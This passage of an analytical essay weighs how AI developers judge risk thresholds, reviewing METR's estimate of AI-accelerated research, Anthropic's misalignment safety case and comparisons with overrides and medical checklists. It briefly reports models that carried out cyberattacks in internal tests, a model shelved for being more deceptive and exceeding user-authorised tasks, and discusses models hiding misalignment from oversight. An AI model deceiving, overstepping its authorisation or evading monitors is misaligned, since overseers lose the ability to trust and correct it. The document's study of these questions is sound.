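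The audience had also changed. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, which gives its lawyers a reason to mention anything that may soon come true. But an investor might also see faster research as good news. The share prices in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) valued the offering at between $58 billion and $64 billion, so Anthropic had a large financial interest in how people read the statement. It's hard to say whether that interest favored declaring the threshold met or waiting.

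### Why 1.9 may or may not be 2

METR's main figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. Brinsa and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) give the results:

| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
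|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Main analysis repeated with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment from all the evidence | About 2 times, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |

Part of the uncertainty is measurement error. If we treat the confidence interval as a rough probability distribution centered on 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. By the earlier calculation, that would be more than enough to justify a precaution. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include and how to convert their results into a measure of progress.

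That conversion matters because a benchmark result is only a percentage of tasks solved. Suppose scores on a test rise from 40% to 50% with one model and from 80% to 90% with its successor. Whether the second gain is more progress depends on how much harder the remaining tasks were. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it assumed difficulty varies across tasks, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Running the same benchmarks again wouldn't show which assumption is right.

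METR also had to choose a baseline period to compare the current pace with, and it used March 2024 to October 2025. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which may differ from the average over that period. If AI had already sped up research by 10% during the baseline period, the true pre-AI rate was lower and the factor is about 2.1. If Anthropic had earlier sustained a pace 10% faster than the baseline average without much help from AI, the factor is about 1.7. Either correction would be easy to defend and would change how far Anthropic seemed to be from the threshold.

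Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. That may partly explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

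Including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The internal models don't fit that explanation. An outsider who carefully applied Anthropic's definition to public information would therefore have reached a different answer from the company's.

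The result can also depend on how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. For October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this.

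If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has raised the pace to only about 1.7 times the baseline. At the same 80% share, AI alone would double the pace only if total progress reached 2.25 times the baseline. Cotra reads the condition less strictly, requiring only that AI be a plausible explanation for the doubling. On November 6, four days before Anthropic announced its own determination, she published her conclusion that the company had already crossed the threshold.

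Anthropic's announcement depended on the word "expect" in its policy, which lets the company call the threshold met while the measured pace is still below two. This is useful if the purpose is to give warning, but someone still has to decide how confident the forecast must be and how far ahead to look. A company that looks six months ahead will usually declare a crossing earlier than one that looks only at its next model. The policy already contained the word in August, when Anthropic's private estimate was just below two and its pace was rising, so Anthropic could arguably have made the same determination then.

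### Asking the staff

Anthropic has also surveyed its employees about how much AI helps them. They know the work, and a survey is much quicker than a controlled experiment. In February 2026, the company argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this conclusion. One weak point was a staff survey; METR (2026) questioned its sample size, how Anthropic framed the questions, and whether the answers were well calibrated.

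Anthropic put the productivity gain from Mythos at about fourfold and said it took the figure seriously. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what that would mean. On one straightforward reading, a fourfold gain means Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

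By October, staff were voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, and said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI makes only that part 12 times as fast. The researcher may honestly answer "12", but the whole week's work goes only about 1.6 times as fast:

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/12) ≈ 1.6

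Some of the benefit may not show up as time saved. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because they took a day or two to code, and that they now try many more. But they still have to wait for computing power to run the experiments, and many of the extra ideas may not work.

Cotra nonetheless argues that if the pace of overall progress has doubled, one should expect roughly a tenfold gain. Models improve both because they get more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes a 3-fold gain a year, for 9-fold in total. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain. If compute still grows 3-fold, algorithms must contribute the other 27-fold, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and its cause, Cotra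 uses a range of two to three times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their labor doesn't double their discoveries. Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally. Algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labor, and a two- to threefold speedup requires four to nine times as much labor. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that the speedup requires about ten times as much. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the staff's figure of 12.

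The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prediction depends heavily on the weight assumed for labor. If labor has weight α in producing algorithmic progress, speeding up that progress by a factor *s* requires labor to increase by a factor of *s*^(1/α). For a speedup of 2.5, labor must increase by a factor of about 6 if the weights are equal (α = 0.5), about 4 if α is 0.7, and about 21 if α is 0.3. Anthropic's staff could have given any answer from 4 to 21 and still seemed to confirm that progress had doubled.

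People with less direct knowledge could be wrong in the other direction. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How OpenAI decided about Astra

OpenAI acted faster on Astra's cyber capabilities. On August 7, 2026, it said it "cannot rule out" that the model was Critical, and announced that it was pausing some work and slowing the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). By August 18, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold, and in early September it concluded that Astra met it.

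OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent "High" without definitive evidence. With Astra, it took precautions before the evidence was definitive but made the formal designation only later, which makes sense because a Critical designation requires much more.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench couldn't settle whether it met the Critical definition, because the benchmark uses known vulnerabilities and the definition is about exploiting unknown flaws or carrying out novel attacks. A model might be excellent at turning known flaws into working attacks but poor at finding new ones. Astra's discovery of two new flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and its attacks on a hardened browser and operating system were much closer to the definition.

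People can check evidence like this more easily than an estimate of research speed. Testers can see whether the attack escapes the sandbox, and the software's maintainers know whether a flaw is new to them. One success shows that the model can do it at least sometimes. Nobody can rerun the past year at Anthropic without AI to see how much slower its research would have been.

### Google DeepMind's early warning

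Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds partly to handle close cases. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, but the company judged it hadn't reached the critical level. Google DeepMind thought a revised version might reach that level within a few months, so it planned to test more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

Google DeepMind's decision, like Anthropic's in November 2026, was about future models. But Google DeepMind announced it as an alert, so readers could tell that the company expected a dangerous capability and hadn't yet found one. Anthropic used the word "met", which it would also have used for an observed doubling, so readers needed the rest of the sentence to know the difference.

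A model can also fall just below an alert threshold. Mistakes there should matter less, because crossing that threshold only obliges the company to look more closely at the model.

### Who makes the final call

Almost any competent person would reach the same answer about a model far below a threshold, but near the threshold the result can depend on who decides. In each of these cases, the company itself decided. METR could say that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold in July, but it had no power to decide whether Anthropic had.

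At Anthropic, the final decision belongs to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish. After METR's assessment, McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to Brinsa. Both men are co-founders. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's November prospectus, a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The Trust could therefore put pressure on the decision-makers, but it doesn't routinely make these decisions itself.

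OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The company announced the conclusion about Astra as its own, so outsiders can't tell whether the group and the leadership agreed. Google DeepMind doesn't name the body that decides.

### What the number made possible

Anthropic's threshold gave outsiders a definite claim to dispute. In August, the company had to commit to a claim about a factor of two. METR could then compare that claim with the company's own indicator, Cotra could argue from METR's figures that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had to explain in November why it now agreed that the threshold was met. Anyone can trace what changed between these statements. When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but outsiders had no numerical threshold against which to check that statement.

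## Structured judgment, overrides and safety cases

A numerical threshold gives outsiders something to check, but it can give an obviously wrong answer in a case that nobody imagined when setting it. Paul Meehl gave an example in his 1954 book comparing formulas with experts. A sociologist has an equation that uses a professor's age, academic field and introversion to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and it gives a 90% chance. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, so the sociologist should ignore the equation.

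### When to overrule a formula

Psychologists still call such exceptions "broken legs", and Meehl's is unusually clear. A doctor can confirm the fracture with an X-ray, and a man who has just broken his leg will almost certainly stay at home, whatever his age or field. The equation leaves out broken legs only because hardly anyone in the data had one. A colleague's impression that the professor seemed tired at lunch would be a much weaker reason to overrule the equation, because the colleague might be mistaken and tired people often go to the cinema anyway.

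In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), Meehl let experts overrule a formula if the situation was "as clear as a broken leg; otherwise, very, very seldom."

Some arithmetic shows why he was so strict. When an expert and a formula disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so overriding the formula improves accuracy only if the expert is right in more than half of the disagreements. If experts override a share *o* of all cases and are right in a share *q* of those, accuracy changes by

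*o* · (2*q* − 1)

If a formula is right 70% of the time, experts who override it in 20% of cases and are right in 40% of those lower overall accuracy to 66%. They may still be quite skilled, since someone who overrode the formula at random would be right only 30% of the time. Experts who override only for clear exceptions, or "broken legs", might do so in 1% of cases and be right in 95% of them, which raises overall accuracy to 70.9%. The average gain is small because such exceptions are rare.

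Experts who can freely override a formula tend to do so too often, because almost every case has something unusual about it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl noted in 1989 that clinicians with this freedom made more wrong changes than right ones. Experts who override the formula also lose its consistency, since two of them may notice different oddities in the same case.

### Overrides in criminal justice

Criminal justice agencies have a lot of data on overrides, because many of their risk assessment tools let staff change the result. In Ontario, staff use a version of the Level of Service Inventory, which adds up 43 items on matters such as criminal record, work and friends, and converts the total into a risk level. They overrode that level for 15.4% of 40,539 people, and 94.1% of the overrides raised it. How often staff overrode the level varied with the person's gender, race and offense.

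A related version, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, predicted reoffending among sex offenders fairly well without overrides. Someone who reoffended had a 77% chance of having scored higher than someone who didn't, and the figure was 74% for both violent and sexual reoffending. Overrides reduced the tool's accuracy, particularly for sex offenders. Assessors using the youth version in a metropolitan region of Québec overrode 32.5% of 597 cases, nearly always to a higher risk level, and this didn't improve its predictions. In Ohio, both the original and the adjusted risk levels predicted whether juveniles would reoffend, but the original levels were more accurate.

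Researchers found much the same with Static-99, a ten-item tool for men convicted of sexual offenses that relies mostly on their age and criminal history. Supervising officers often disagreed about when to override it, and their overrides made it slightly less accurate. R. Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon (2009) found three studies of overrides to predictions of sexual reoffending, and the overrides lowered accuracy in all three.

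But accuracy improved when officers adjusted the score using risk factors from another assessment tool. The officers had a list of these factors, which researchers already had reason to think were predictive. An override can apparently help when it adds good evidence that the formula lacks.

These studies are hard to interpret. If staff raise someone's risk level, that person may get closer supervision, which could prevent a crime and make a correct override look mistaken. Closer supervision could also uncover more violations, which would make the override look better. Some assessors may also raise a sex offender's level because another offense would be terrible, even if it is unlikely. Only 3.7% of the sex offenders assessed with the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory committed another sexual offense. Severity is a good reason to supervise someone more closely, but a rating that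 includes it predicts reoffending less accurately.

### Twenty factors and a final judgment

Structured professional judgment allows for exceptions by design. The best-known example is the HCR-20, which Christopher Webster and colleagues published in Canada in 1995 to help clinicians assess whether someone is likely to be violent. It is named for its 20 historical, clinical and risk-management items. Ten concern the person's history, such as earlier violence and problems with drugs or alcohol. Five concern their recent mental state, including how well they understand their own condition, and five concern their future circumstances, such as where they will live and who will support them.

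In the third version, from 2013, the assessor rates each factor as present, possibly or partly present, or absent, and separately rates how relevant it is to this person's violence. The assessor then explains in writing why the person has been violent, describes how it could happen again, and plans how to prevent it. Finally, the assessor rates the overall risk as low, moderate or high. The manual has no formula for turning the 20 ratings into the final one, so a patient with few of the risk factors who has bought a knife and named a victim can be rated high without an override.

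The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon compared methods of predicting sexual reoffending by measuring the gap between the average scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders, in standard deviations. The gap was 0.67 for actuarial tools, 0.46 for structured professional judgment and 0.42 for unstructured judgment, although the figure for structured professional judgment came from only six studies. Min Yang, Stephen Wong and Jeremy Coid (2010) compared nine tools for predicting violence in general, including the HCR-20 and several actuarial ones, and found that they all predicted about equally well.

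In 2025, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues found an advantage over unstructured judgment for the tools' total scores. Researchers often add up the HCR-20's ratings to get such a score, even though the manual tells clinicians to reach their conclusion in another way. If the total predicts violence well, the items are probably well chosen, but the clinician's final judgment may not add anything to them.

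Another reason for clinicians to prefer the method is that it helps them decide what to do about a patient's risk. If a hospital knows that a patient becomes violent when he stops taking his medication, it can make a plan, which it couldn't do from a score of 24 alone. This benefit carries over to AI more easily than the accuracy figures do, because there have been no AI catastrophes to use in choosing the 20 factors.

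### How a safety case works

A list of factors shows what an expert considered but not how those factors led to the conclusion. A safety case is meant to show both. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and others have since adopted it for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, and report as evidence that the model failed 40 laboratory-planning tasks. In its argument, the developer has to explain why those failures support the claim. It might say that the tasks cover every step a novice would find difficult, that nobody could succeed without those steps, and that the testers got the model's best performance. Anyone who doubts the claim can then check whether each of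 these premises is true.

Developers can easily leave out the argument that connects a safety case's evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues found a template for AI safety cases that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. In a larger case, engineers split the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, and often draw the result as a diagram.

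*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins and colleagues think most work on AI safety cases starts too late, after the developer has built the model. Aircraft engineers use both test results and explanations of their design decisions to argue that a plane is safe, and they keep the safety case up to date until the plane leaves service.

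### Anthropic's eight claims

The August 2026 Risk Report has one of the most detailed public arguments of this kind. It concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic asks whether a misaligned model could use its access to an organization's systems to make a catastrophe more likely, and answers with eight claims:

| Claim | What it states, in simplified form |
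|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight without anyone noticing |
| 2 | Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that is unknown and affects most of a model's behavior is very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low |
| 5 | Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 |
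| 6 | Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claim 3 |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen |
| 8 | The risk from misalignment that someone creates on purpose is low |

For each kind of misalignment, the calculation behind these claims is roughly

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm it would cause if nobody intervened × chance that nobody stops it

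Anthropic has already seen some misalignment, so the first factor is high for that kind, and the case depends on claims 2 and 5. For severe misalignment that affects most of a model's behavior, Anthropic is less confident that it could stop the harm, so the case depends almost entirely on claim 3. A reader who rejects claim 3 can see that claim 6 adds little support.

Anthropic supports claim 3 with four arguments. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments in deliberately training models to misbehave and the way it trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes that the four arguments together make it "very unlikely". No formula combines the four ratings, so this step still relies on holistic judgment.

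It also matters whether the arguments could all fail for the same reason. Suppose a model is severely misaligned and each of the four arguments has a one-in-five chance of missing it. If they fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But if there is a 5% chance that the model can hide well enough to defeat all four at once, the overall chance of missing it is about 30 times as high. This makes claim 1 the most important of the eight, because Anthropic often reasons that it would have seen signs of a problem if there were one, and that is reassuring only if models can't hide the signs.

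Part of claim 5 has the opposite structure, a chain of four steps that must all hold. If each step is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chain is only about 66% likely to hold. Lengthening a safety case can therefore weaken it, because although another independent argument strengthens claim 3, another necessary step makes claim 5 less likely to hold.

With an argument, a company can take account of events that nobody wrote a test for. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February and raised the rating to "low" in August, after three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). But Anthropic hadn't said in advance how many such incidents would change the rating, or by how much, so another company could have kept the rating at "very low" after the same incidents.

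### Arguing for what one hopes is true

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually know which conclusion they want. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared it had assumed the plane was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork, and it missed the main dangers. The manufacturer had left 40% of the hazards it identified "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

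Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues see a similar worry in the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's objection that safety cases would have bad "epistemic effects" on AI companies, meaning they would make people there think less clearly about risk. Greenblatt would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also wants more evidence before more verification. She argues that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and that outside investigators should test their own hypotheses instead of checking the company's argument line by line.

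Anthropic's second claim, that expected harm from known misalignment was low, shows how this can happen. Anthropic published it before it had reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Mythos 5, one of the two main models under assessment. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed this, but someone trying to find out whether the claim was true would have wanted to read those transcripts first.

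Defenders can reply that a written argument at least lets critics identify which of its claims are wrong, whereas they have very little to examine if an executive says only that a model seems safe. Several reviews have now tested this reply.

The first review was of a practice version of a safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was very low but not completely negligible. METR and a separate team at Anthropic each reviewed the argument. Both disagreed with parts of it but accepted the conclusion, as Bowman recounts in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*.

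METR was harsher about the February 2026 argument that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". The argument also considered only full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before then. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in an important field.

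The October 2026 review of the misalignment argument was a stricter test of whether a written case can be assessed without other evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that they could still question the report's methodology. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. The written steps therefore exposed the argument to challenge. But reviewers who have only the argument can't check whether the company interpreted the transcripts correctly or left out an experiment that went badly.

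Reviewers who find serious faults in an argument but still accept its conclusion must have other reasons to believe it. METR had its own test results, so accepting Anthropic's conclusion was sensible. A reader without such evidence might see METR's agreement and give Anthropic's argument more credit than METR did.

### Making someone argue the other side

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the review that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines require for training safety cases. After the training team finishes its safety case, a member of another team looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk separately and writes a "dissent report", to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice president of research, then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. If someone later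 discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, OpenAI is supposed to start a plan to pause every affected run.

Haddon-Cave had a similar aim when he proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that authors would think about danger from the start. Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered this idea and rejected it. OpenAI keeps the safety case and adds a critic. The training team may still write an optimistic argument, but the company's leaders will have read the objections. How much this helps depends on who writes the dissent, because an ambitious employee may not want to embarrass a colleague who could be on their next promotion panel.

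Giving several people a veto stops more dangerous runs but also more safe ones. If three reviewers judge independently, and each would stop half of all dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones, together they would stop about 88% of the dangerous runs and 27% of the safe ones. Colleagues who have read the same documents won't judge independently, so both percentages would be lower in practice.

Neither these procedures nor Anthropic's "strong argument" standard determines whether an argument is good enough, so someone still has to decide. A company could make that decision easier to check by stating in advance what would lead it to withdraw each claim. In August, for example, Anthropic could have described an incident that would raise its misalignment rating from "low" to "moderate", which would have made such an incident harder to explain away afterward.

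### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

Under OpenAI's guidelines, a reviewer can veto a training run even if everyone else thinks it is safe, but can't override a colleague's veto.

That same month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 28, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

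Whether this was an override depends on what those standards were. If the model missed a fixed passing score, OpenAI was following its own rule. If the company's rules would have permitted the release but its leaders held the model back, they overrode the rules by being more cautious than required. Outsiders can't tell which happened by reading the Preparedness Framework, because neither deception nor exceeding instructions is among the three capability areas it tracks.

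Overriding the rules to release a model requires much more confidence than overriding them to hold one back. If releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as holding back a safe one, as assumed earlier, a 10% chance of danger is enough to hold back a model that the rules would clear, but a company should be more than 90% sure of safety before releasing one that the rules would stop. Overrides toward caution could therefore be worth making even if most turn out to be unnecessary. They would score poorly in a study that only counted correct predictions, like the Static-99 studies.

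The incentives also differ from those in criminal justice. An assessor who lowers a prisoner's risk level may end up in the newspapers if the prisoner kills someone, but one who raises it unnecessarily will probably never find out. This may partly explain why assessors so often override upward, at the expense of people who would never have reoffended. An AI company loses revenue when it delays a model, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Its managers will therefore be tempted to lower the risk rating, which is the override that requires more confidence, and clauses that relax a policy when rivals don't comply give them a written reason to do so. It makes sense to let one worried reviewer delay a release, but to require written reasons and a second approval from anyone who wants to release a model that the rules would stop.

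Delays still have drawbacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases, and a company that can always hold a model back at the last minute may put off fixing a bad test. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but that doesn't show the September decision was unnecessary, because nobody outside the company saw how GPT-6.1 would have behaved with millions of users.

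Researchers could count the overrides in Ontario because the files contained both the original and adjusted risk levels. OpenAI could keep the same kind of record by writing down the decision its rules alone would have produced for GPT-6.1 Astra, along with what its leaders decided and why.

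## Whether checklists and guidelines improve outcomes

A company can choose the right safeguards for a model and its staff can still fail to put them in place or keep them running. Nobody has measured whether AI companies that follow written procedures cause less harm than those that don't. Medical researchers have studied the equivalent question for decades, because hospitals treat many similar patients and record which of them die. Several famous checklists and protocols did very well in their first large study but much less well when other hospitals tried them.

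### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The team goes through them aloud before giving the anesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are simple checks, such as whether the sponge count is complete. Others make people talk to each other. Everyone gives their name and role, for example, and the surgeon says how much blood the patient might lose.

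Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. By the time the study came out, Britain, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had set up national programs to use the checklist, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009).

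Ontario followed in 2010, when its health ministry began publishing how often each hospital used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared outcomes over three months before and three months after each hospital introduced a checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not a significant change. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. Many of the operations were minor, but the result was similar for patients who stayed in the hospital, whose death rate went from 1.71% to 1.58%.

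The Ontario study is consistent with the checklist having a modest benefit. Its confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which rules out anything like the near-halving in the first study. If the drop in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, the checklist prevented about 64 deaths in three months, which would be well worth a few minutes of conversation per operation.

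Both studies compared patients before and after the change, with no control group, so any other improvement over the same period would also count as an effect of the checklist. If complications were already falling by 3% a month, they would be 42% lower after a year and a half without a checklist. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year to limit this problem. But hospital staff knew they were in a study, and people often work more carefully when they think someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect).

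At one hospital in the first study, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist plausibly caused both changes. At another hospital, staff carried out all six of the safety steps that the researchers measured for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The six steps can't explain that fall, but better communication within the team or the flaws in the study's design might.

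### What Ontario's hospitals reported

The two studies probably differed most in how the hospitals introduced the list. In the first, each hospital picked one to four operating rooms and had a local leader with the administration's support. The researchers told that leader where the hospital was falling short and visited every site. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational program, but the province didn't require formal team training and hospitals introduced the list in their own ways. More than a third started in April 2010, shortly before public reporting began.

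Ontario's hospitals then reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. In the first study, which had good results, staff carried out all six measured steps for only 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2%. These figures measure different things, because a hospital could count an operation as compliant if a nurse recorded that the team had used the list, even if the surgeon was on the phone while someone read it out. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014) covers an editorial by the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape, who doubted that Ontario's teams were using the list that often.

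Teams at a Dutch hospital fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. According to Urbach and colleagues, the odds of death fell by 77% for those patients and didn't fall for patients with a partly completed list. Completing the checklist may not explain all of the difference, because a team trying to save someone who is bleeding to death has less time for a checklist, so the patients with incomplete lists may have been sicker to begin with.

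Later studies suggest that the checklist can help. Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomized the order in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals started using it. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though the fall in deaths wasn't statistically significant. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary program that helped teams adopt the checklist. Their death rate after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose slightly. However, hospitals that volunteered for the program and completed it may already have been better run than the others.

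### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Ontario's ministry had also noticed an earlier success in Michigan, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*. Doctors in intensive care often put a catheter into a large vein to deliver drugs, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006) asked Michigan's intensive care units to follow five steps: washing hands, covering the patient with sterile drapes, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin if possible, and removing the catheter as soon as the patient no longer needs it.

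In the 103 units that reported data, the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days after 16 to 18 months. A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. This study had no control group either.

England then tried to repeat the result in a program called Matching Michigan. Julian Bion and colleagues (2013) reported on 215 intensive care units, which joined in successive groups. Over 20 months, the average infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost the same as Michigan's final rate.

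Because the groups joined at different times, Bion and colleagues could see that infections were also falling in units that hadn't started yet. A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed this and made the program look very successful. The decline didn't speed up after a unit's staff had their training. Infections that patients caught before reaching intensive care also fell, and the program couldn't have prevented those. English hospitals had already been under pressure for years to reduce infections, so the decline would probably have continued without the program.

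Some of Michigan's improvement may have had similar causes. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much.

### A protocol for sepsis

Randomized trials deal with this problem directly, and four good ones have tested a protocol called early goal-directed therapy. It is used to treat septic shock, in which an infection causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure. For the first six hours, doctors adjust fluids, drugs and blood transfusions to reach numerical targets, including one for the oxygen level in a large vein near the heart, which they monitor with a special catheter.

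Emanuel Rivers and colleagues (2001) tested the protocol at one hospital in Detroit and found a large benefit. Results from three much larger trials, ProCESS, ARISE and ProMISe, came out in 2014 and 2015.

| Trial | Where | Patients | Deaths with the protocol | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers and colleagues | One US hospital | 263 | 30.5% in the hospital | 46.5% |
| ProCESS | 31 US hospitals | 1,341 | 21.0% within 60 days | 18.9% |
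| ARISE | 51 hospitals, mostly in Australia and New Zealand | 1,600 | 18.6% within 90 days | 18.8% |
| ProMISe | 56 English hospitals | 1,260 | 29.5% within 90 days | 29.2% |

None of the differences in the three later trials was significant. ProCESS had a third group of patients, whose doctors followed a simpler protocol that didn't require the special catheter, and 18.2% of them died. Doctors who used their own judgment therefore did about as well as doctors who followed either protocol.

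Doctors' judgment had changed since 2001, though. Partly because of the Detroit trial, hospitals had spent more than a decade teaching staff to recognize sepsis early and give antibiotics and fluids quickly. ARISE and ProMISe required doctors to start antibiotics before a patient could enter the trial. The later trials therefore tested what the rest of the protocol added for patients who were already getting prompt treatment, which was very little. They don't show how much the protocol would have helped at an average hospital in 2001, where usual care was worse.

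The Detroit result may also have been partly luck, since it came from one hospital and a few dozen fewer deaths would be enough to produce it. Either way, how much a written procedure helps depends on what people would have done without it. Adopting a rival's testing rules could help a careless AI company a lot but might add little at one that already tests its models carefully.

### Do guidelines change what doctors do?

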